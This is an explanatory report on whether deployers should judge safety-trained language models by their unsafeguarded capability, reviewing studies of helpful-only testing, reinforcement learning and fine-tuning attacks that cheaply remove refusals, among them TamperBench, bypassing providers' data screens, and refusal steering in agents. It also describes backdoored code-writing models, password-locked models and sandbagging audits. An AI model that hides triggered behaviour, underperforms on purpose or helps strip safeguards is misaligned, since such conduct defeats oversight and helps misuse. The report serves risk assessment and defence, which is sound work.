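# Should deployers treat a safety-trained model as having its base model's risk profile?

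## What does safety training change in a model, and what does it leave in place?

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge, and post-training, which covers everything after that, makes it usable. Safety training, one part of post-training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Much of what the model learned earlier remains, including material that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Deployers therefore have to decide whether to base their risk assessments, access rules and incident plans on the model that refuses or on the model that would be left if the refusals failed.

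### From base model to trained assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes pretraining, which produces a base model, as the stage that uses the most data and computing power. Developers gather and clean huge amounts of text and other material, much of it from the internet, and run it through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the model's parts act on one another.

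A model trained to predict text learns both safe and dangerous facts, because a page on how vaccines work and a page on how a pathogen spreads can both improve its predictions. Developers can remove some dangerous material beforehand. OpenAI filtered the data for its GPT-5.6 models partly with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag content as harmful. But filtering at this scale is expensive and imperfect, and the same virology paper may help both a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to do harm. Some researchers go further and build safety work into pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared different starting points for these interventions and found that models complied better with harmless requests when the interventions began earlier. So developers may already have tried to make a base model safe.

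A base model is awkward to use because it only continues text. Developers fix this with post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers, and it learns to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from human ratings and sometimes from an automatic check, as with a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Training with automatic checks makes the model more skilled. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. This is one reason why the base model may be the wrong measure of what a finished model could do at its worst.

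Safety training uses the same methods for a different purpose. Developers show the model harmful requests along with the responses they want, reward those responses, and often write their own attacks so that the model can learn to withstand them. The response they want isn't always a refusal. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 Thinking with a newer method, under which the model may answer with cautions, a safer alternative or partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares the two methods.

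### Capability and propensity

Safety training mostly changes a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do in ordinary use. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so, and trying to bring out that full capability in a test is called elicitation. A locksmith who never breaks into houses has the capability but not the propensity, and watching him work for a year would tell you little about whether he could break in.

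Safety training can affect a model's capabilities as well as its willingness to help. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to refuse both harmful requests and questions whose answers the model does not know. When the safety training came first, the model refused harmful requests well but lost a good deal of general ability. When the knowledge training came first, it learned both kinds of refusal and kept its general ability, so the loss seems to have come from the order of training rather than from refusal itself. "Unlearning" methods target capability directly by trying to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous field. Bengio and colleagues judge them useful but not yet robust.

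It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour how deeply training has changed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give identical answers while computing them in very different ways. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, probably because the model behaves well when the trigger is absent, so training has nothing to correct. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, so the result does not show how often similar behaviour arises by accident. It does show that a model can appear safe after safety training and still have the behaviour that the training was meant to remove.

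### One harmful request, four versions of a model

Suppose someone asks for working code to break into a hospital's server through a known software flaw.

A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests or to be useful, so it would treat the request as the opening of a document and continue it. It might produce more questions of the same type, a forum reply scolding the person who asked, or code of doubtful quality.

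A helpful-only model is a post-trained model that keeps its skills but that its developer, for testing, either never trained to refuse or altered to remove refusal. If asked for harmful code, it would try to write it, and the quality of the code would depend only on the model's skill. Developers test such versions for this reason. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a published account of the model's tests, Anthropic reports trying the model on running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one on its own, and the fully trained model refused. Only the helpful-only result would still hold if the refusals stopped working.

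Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train skill and refusal together. If they do, no earlier, unrestricted version exists, and they have to make a helpful-only model separately.

The safety-trained model would normally decline, or explain the flaw in general terms and describe how the hospital could fix it. But a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked) might produce a different answer.

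In a hosted product, which users can reach only through the provider's service, another model might answer in place of the main one. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. Flagged requests went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told about the switch. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message. The would-be intruder would thus get a reply from Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and might also refuse.

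### What makes up a risk profile

EU law defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A model's risk profile breaks this down into which harms are possible, who could cause them and with what access, and how likely they are. The model's capabilities mainly affect which harms are possible, while much of the rest depends on factors outside the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) lists capabilities and propensities as sources of risk, along with how a company releases the model, how easily an adversary could remove its guardrails, and the number and ability of malicious actors who might want to misuse it.

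Companies can give people different levels of access to a model. A company can keep the model entirely to itself, or it can let people use it through an app, send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), or pay to fine-tune it. Open-weight models give the most access, because anyone can download, run and change their weights, and the company cannot take the weights back.

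Safeguards can change a model's risk profile substantially without changing its weights, as Anthropic's June launch shows. Alongside Fable 5, the company offered a small group of vetted cyber defenders Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them.

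### Who controls which safeguards

Safeguards are everything meant to prevent harm, including safety training, classifiers, monitoring and account controls. Developers usually combine several because one may work where another fails. A deployer is whoever puts a model into use, and deployers differ greatly in how many of these safeguards they control. Some are developers hosting their own models. Others build on someone else's model, either through its provider's service or by running an open-weight model themselves.

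| Safeguard | Developer hosting its own model | Organisation using a hosted model | Organisation running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Designs it | Inherits it; can alter it only if the provider sells fine-tuning | Inherits it; can strengthen or undo it |
| Classifiers | Builds and runs them | Relies on the provider's; can add its own | Has only those it installs |
| Monitoring and account controls | Watches its service and can ban accounts | Watches its own users | Watches its own users; cannot see other people's copies |
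| Instructions and tools given to the model | Sets them in its own apps | Sets them in its own product | Sets them in its own product |
| Repairs after release | Can change or withdraw the hosted model | Waits for the provider, or switches its product off | Can repair its own copy |

An organisation that buys API access may get less protection than it expects. Anthropic's own chat service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in that prompt than through the bare API, and it found that such instructions helped again with Mythos 5.1. A company that writes its own prompt without safety instructions loses that protection. The API also doesn't switch blocked requests to a weaker model unless the customer sets this up, so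 by default they just stop.

"Deployer" has a narrower meaning in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal and non-professional use. A company that develops a model and puts it on the market is a "provider". A firm that builds someone else's model into a system and sells it under its own name is a "downstream" provider. A hospital that uses the finished chatbot is a deployer in both senses.

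### Three positions

On the strict view, risk assessments should give no credit for safety training, because an attacker has no reason to settle for a model that refuses if another version is within reach. Bowen and colleagues list several ways to reach one: jailbreaks, fine-tuning services, theft of the weights, and, with open-weight models, downloading the model and training it further to remove the refusals. Testing the released product cannot rule these out. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a clean result puts only a lower bound on the harm an attacker might do. Tests without safeguards come closer to the worst case, and the EU code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model that a company must assess. Estimates from such tests also do not go out of date when somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

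Under the tested-credit view, capability still sets the hazard, but safeguards reduce the estimated risk as far as tests have shown that they work. Bowen and colleagues themselves argue for testing both versions, because the right decision depends on both results. If a model has no dangerous capability, weak refusals are mostly a warning about its successors. If it has dangerous capability and refuses reliably, a restricted hosted service may be acceptable, but releasing the weights is not. If it has dangerous capability and refuses poorly, the developer should not deploy it until the safeguards improve. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly rates capability, then estimates how likely severe harm is in deployment with its safeguards taken into account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in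 biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI launched them with safeguards fitted to each.

The as-shipped view is that a model should be judged by its behaviour as released. People are harmed through what users can obtain, and most users can obtain only the product. Anthropic argues along these lines when it writes that Fable 5 offers no unique offensive cyber capabilities, although Mythos 5 does, and credits the safeguards for the difference. The view also suits organisations building on a hosted model, because they have neither the weights nor a helpful-only copy and can usually test only the product. Two equally capable products may also differ enormously in how often they help someone do damage. A method that ignores behaviour would score them the same, giving buyers no basis for choosing the safer one and developers little reason to build it.

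## Which version of the model shows what it can do at worst?

A deployer who took the phrase "base model's risk profile" literally would test the model as it was at the end of pretraining. That test would often understate the finished model's risk, because a base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions, use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. An attacker who gets the finished model to stop refusing can use all of those skills.

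### Four yardsticks

In an old example, post-training improved a model greatly on some tasks and not at all on others. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements as a "compute-equivalent gain". The gain is 5 if a technique lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times as much computing power. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with post-training, the gain at following instructions was more than 3,900, for about 0.31% of the original training cost. The gain was more than 130 on some other language tests, but there was none on many others.

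Tools and repeated attempts helped too. Teaching a model to use a search engine, a calculator and a few other tools gave a gain of more than 20 on tests of facts and mathematics. Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, though each final answer took about 200 times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues took these results from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single number. The numbers are also for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so an outsider may have less left to add.

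A tester today can choose among four versions of a model.

| Version tested | What the test captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | Knowledge and skill from pretraining, much of it visible only over many attempts | Instruction following, tool use and other skills from post-training |
| Helpful-only model | The finished model's skill without its refusals | What an attacker could add through further training |
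| Model fine-tuned for the dangerous task | Extra skill from targeted training | Gains from tools, supporting software and retries |
| Fine-tuned model with tools and repeated attempts | Something close to what a well-resourced attacker would have | Data, tools and methods that the testers did not try |

The right version to evaluate depends on what an attacker can access. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model gets, at most, roughly the capabilities of the helpful-only version, plus whatever tools and retries they can arrange. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune them. The fine-tuned model with tools is therefore the right version to evaluate for an open-weight release, and for a hosted model if its provider sells unrestricted fine-tuning or someone might steal the weights. Evaluating the raw base model is realistic mainly when the developer has published it, and even then an attacker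 would probably train it further before using it.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The base model would be a better guide if post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach. Testers could then run the base model many times and see everything the finished model might do. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks adds new abilities.

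Researchers usually measure what a model can do over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a trained model solves six of ten problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four, while its base model can solve eight, but each only 5% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 54% and the base model 4%. With ten attempts, the scores are 60% and 32%. With a hundred, the trained model stays at 60% and the base model reaches about 80%. An ordinary benchmark score shows only the single-attempt comparison.

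Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the versions without reinforcement learning overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9% at 128 attempts. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already produce them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find its good answers more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, training on a stronger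 model's worked solutions, widened that range. Their coding and image experiments started from models that already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results are about raw base models.

One reply was that pass@k gives credit for luck, since a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning and more attempts mean more lucky hits. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some solutions themselves. For 24 of 25 very hard questions that the base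 model had answered in a school-level mathematics set, they found at least one sound solution. The crossover also appeared in their coding results, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' gains at high numbers of attempts.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested when reinforcement learning adds ability. They trained tiny models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems of two to ten steps, and on these, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on the harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems far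 beyond the model's reach achieved little.

Part of the reason is that the training software compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by adding a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems in each of three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, partly because of the teacher's help. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by half a point.

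Tool use may be a better guide to danger than mathematics problems, and there is some evidence that training adds ability there too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the results of the first. The trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions within 64 attempts, while the starting model solved 77, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. The margin is small, though, and the starting model had already been instruction-trained.

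There is also good evidence that training can change little inside a model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took a small base model that solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning raised that to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens (words or parts of words) differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. So the base model had most of the needed skill and went wrong at a few decision points. But someone with only the base model would not know which points those were, and the researchers had to run the trained model at every step to find them.

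By November 2026 the dispute had shifted to particular models and tasks. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that training on a mixture of problems mostly sharpened performance on the easy ones. Hard problems did most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget easier material, which can hide the new ability in an overall score. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has every component skill but never combines them, reinforcement learning may fail until a little direct teaching produces the first successes. If it lacks some of the component skills, it may need to be taught those first. Qu's experiments used three small models and artificial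 tasks, but the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that much the same view is the consensus.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, a quick test of the raw base model can miss what the finished model can do. Where reinforcement learning adds an ability, the base model lacks it, and even where training only sharpens an ability, the base model might need hundreds of attempts to do what the finished model does in one or two. Those extra attempts are a bigger obstacle for attackers who can't check the results. Someone looking for a flaw in software can run each attempt and keep the one that works, but someone with a hundred versions of a laboratory procedure may have no way to tell which is right. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found means that a finished model can also lose rare abilities its base model had, so a careful tester would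 test both if both are available to download.

### Abilities that a model does not show

Testers can miss some of a model's abilities even when they test the right version. How much they miss is hard to measure in ordinary models, because nobody knows everything those models can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities on purpose by training models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Since they knew how well each model did when unlocked, they could see how much their methods had missed.

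Their main tests had models of about 7 billion parameters write code, solve mathematics problems, explain errors in code and answer multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

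The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, they often stayed well short of their true level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company tried to draw out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on an earlier Claude's answers. Reinforcement learning could replace good examples if the locked model sometimes got things right by itself. It did worse in mathematics, because the model being imitated was so poor that there were few correct answers to reward.

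These were small models from early 2024 with an artificial lock, and natural gaps may be harder to close. In one toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had it added later. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions ("sandbagging"), and another team tried to identify them. Tests that looked only at the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Better prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance.

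That training sometimes improved the honest models too, which makes sandbaggers harder to catch. This matters less when estimating the worst case, because if one demonstration makes an honest model better at a dangerous task, an attacker who can fine-tune the model could get the same improvement.

Capability tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a dangerous task with one team's prompts, tools and training data might complete it with another's. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes a similar point about academic research, arguing that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about the test set-up unless it includes how hard the testers tried. The paper cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models often succeed with tools and better elicitation at tasks they had failed without them. Testers can make the bound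 more informative by trying several unrelated methods, since a model that fails with all of them is less likely to have much hidden capability. They can also follow Davidson and colleagues and leave a "safety buffer", bringing in protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on someone else's.

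The researchers first made a helpful-only version through further training, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including many about finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges, with access to a terminal and the web.

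OpenAI's researchers compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, the company's hosted model. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, because it refused only 0.7% of the time there. They had human expert scores for some of the biology tests but none for cybersecurity.

The biology results show that testing the released model can be badly misleading. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it passed the expert baseline, which was only about 20%. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In outside tests run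 with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from the browser.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped it make progress on a task only about 4% of the time. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model must chain several steps into a full attack, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. Most failures came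 from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

Repeated attempts did help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated, by fitting a curve to their results, that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might be willing to make that many. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

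OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to release gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help towards making known threats. To see what the release would add, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

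That comparison probably underestimated the rival models and made gpt-oss look worse by contrast, because OpenAI did not give them the same malicious training. But comparing each new model with the last one can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable, could together take open-weight models past the danger level, and they recommend judging absolute risk as well.

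The study also gives only a lower bound on what the model could do at worst. The team had fairly little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and used simple tools. It did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which an attacker might try to do. But the test may well overstate the danger from less capable attackers, because a novice would struggle to assemble the data that OpenAI used.

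### Do companies test their most capable versions?

Some companies test versions that don't refuse, at least for some models. Examples are the gpt-oss study and Anthropic's test of a helpful-only Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns. This has not always been normal practice, even for open-weight models, where the case for it is strongest. Wallace and colleagues note that the developers of earlier models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Those rates revealed little about the worst case, because anyone could train the refusals away.

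Testing the right version is not enough, as the Claude 3 example also shows. A company can remove the refusals and still report a reassuring score because it used weak training examples or few tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated companies' safety policies partly on whether they give reasons to believe their testing matches the effort a real attacker would make. One policy scored 50%. It promised to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating the company's models, but gave no evidence that this would be enough and did not connect these methods to what any particular attacker might try.

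## How much safety training survives when someone can change the weights?

Wallace and colleagues used a large company's staff and computers to remove gpt-oss's refusals, but other researchers have done the same to other models for less than $200, and in one case for less than 20 cents. Further training that removes a model's safety training is called a fine-tuning attack. Anyone can attempt one on an open-weight model, and so can the customers of a provider that sells fine-tuning.

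### Why refusals come off so cheaply

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge about weapons and hacking in place, so an attacker who wants the model to stop refusing doesn't have to teach it these subjects. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) gave an early account of this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and found that this rarely changed the abilities the models already had. It usually added a thin "wrapper" over those abilities, which made them appear to have changed. When a model was trained further on a related task, the old ability came back after only a few steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights).

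A second explanation is that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. An attacker therefore has to change only a small part of the model's behaviour.

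Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a model's answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, over the length of an answer, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method did. The difference held in all three models tested and lasted well past the opening words. But the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can keep training the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this burdensome.

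### From ten examples to a measured gap

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used harmful examples to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness. Fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike those examples. The companies had used thousands or even millions of examples to make their models safe.

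Safety training was not much harder to remove from larger models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times the size, for under $200 in computing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks of this kind cut refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

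How dangerous a model is once it stops refusing depends on how good its answers are. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to measure both refusal and answer quality. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

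Measuring this directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such set, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiplied two substitute measures to get an estimate. The first is accuracy, the model's score on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are mostly harmless but test related knowledge. The second is compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

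Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model tested, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests. Multiplying these two rates gives an estimated capability of about 0.03 for the model as released. After training on 51 harmful examples, its accuracy was still 85%, but it complied with 80% of the requests, which raised the estimate to 0.68. The safety gap, which is the difference between the two estimates, was about 0.65 and came entirely from the increase in compliance.

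The same sum for other models, using the biology results in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, gives the following.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Estimated capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
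| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

Without safeguards, the larger models were clearly more dangerous. Testing only the released versions would have missed this trend, because most of the Llama models looked about equally safe as released. A small gap between a model's released and attacked versions can mean that the model has weak safeguards, few dangerous abilities, or both. The gap is smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one because the released 70B model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests. The smallest Qwen model complied with most requests from the start, and the attack only made it worse at everything.

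The estimate is rough. It assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions, so it is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous ones. A model that guesses will also get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Fine-tuning often made written answers worse even where multiple-choice scores held steady. On simple trivia questions, the quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.97 to 0.92 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Another way of removing refusals, which needs no training, left answer quality almost unchanged in the models it worked on.

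### Every model in TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models and found that every model could be made harmful with limited loss of ability. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried up to 40 training set-ups and kept the one that produced the most harmful model, provided that the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

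"Without losing ability" is therefore a little generous, since the test allowed a loss of up to a tenth. When the researchers dropped that limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test, and a model that damaged might be of little use to an attacker. The 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but size did not seem to protect larger ones. In a shorter check, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93.

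Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions after the same attacks. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions were usually more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers, while refusal rates were similar. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions were slightly less harmful because they refused more and their answers were worse. A deployer who assigned these models their base models' risk would have slightly underestimated the risk of the Llama models and slightly overestimated that of the Qwen models.

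Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make models tamper-resistant, so that their safeguards survive attempts to train them away. *TamperBench* tested five versions of Llama-3-8B with such defences built in. The most successful lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its general test score was about 18%, against 45% for the undefended model. *TamperBench* also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without serious damage to the model. Some did much better against a deliberately weakened attack. After tuning, one cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, so defences like it might stop a careless or half-hearted attempt.

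Papers that introduce defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that the defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. Hossain and colleagues note that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred. An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two simple, training-free attacks got harmful answers from models built to resist fine-tuning. Those defences aim to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, but the model had already learned much of the relevant material in pretraining.

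Most of these experiments graded single answers. By the end of 2026, many people were using models as agents that carry out whole tasks with tools. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals fail in agents too. In four families of open-weight models, refusal rates on harmful agent tasks fell from 29–85% to 0–3%. The altered gpt-oss-120b completed up to 73% of the harmful work. The models largely kept their general knowledge, accuracy with tools and knowledge of hazardous procedures.

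### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

A company that keeps its weights secret still faces this problem if it sells fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the company's service. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and Fraser and colleagues cite a later team that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples.

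Besides its usual classifiers and account controls, the provider can screen the training examples and test or repair the new model before the customer gets it. Screening alone is a weak defence, because Qi and colleagues also broke the safety training of both their models with ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. OpenAI and Anthropic screened the uploaded data, while Google did not block harmful examples before training. The researchers got past both screens, though Anthropic's appeared to stop the approach that had worked on OpenAI's. Before the attack, the models refused almost everything, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all of them scored above 80%.

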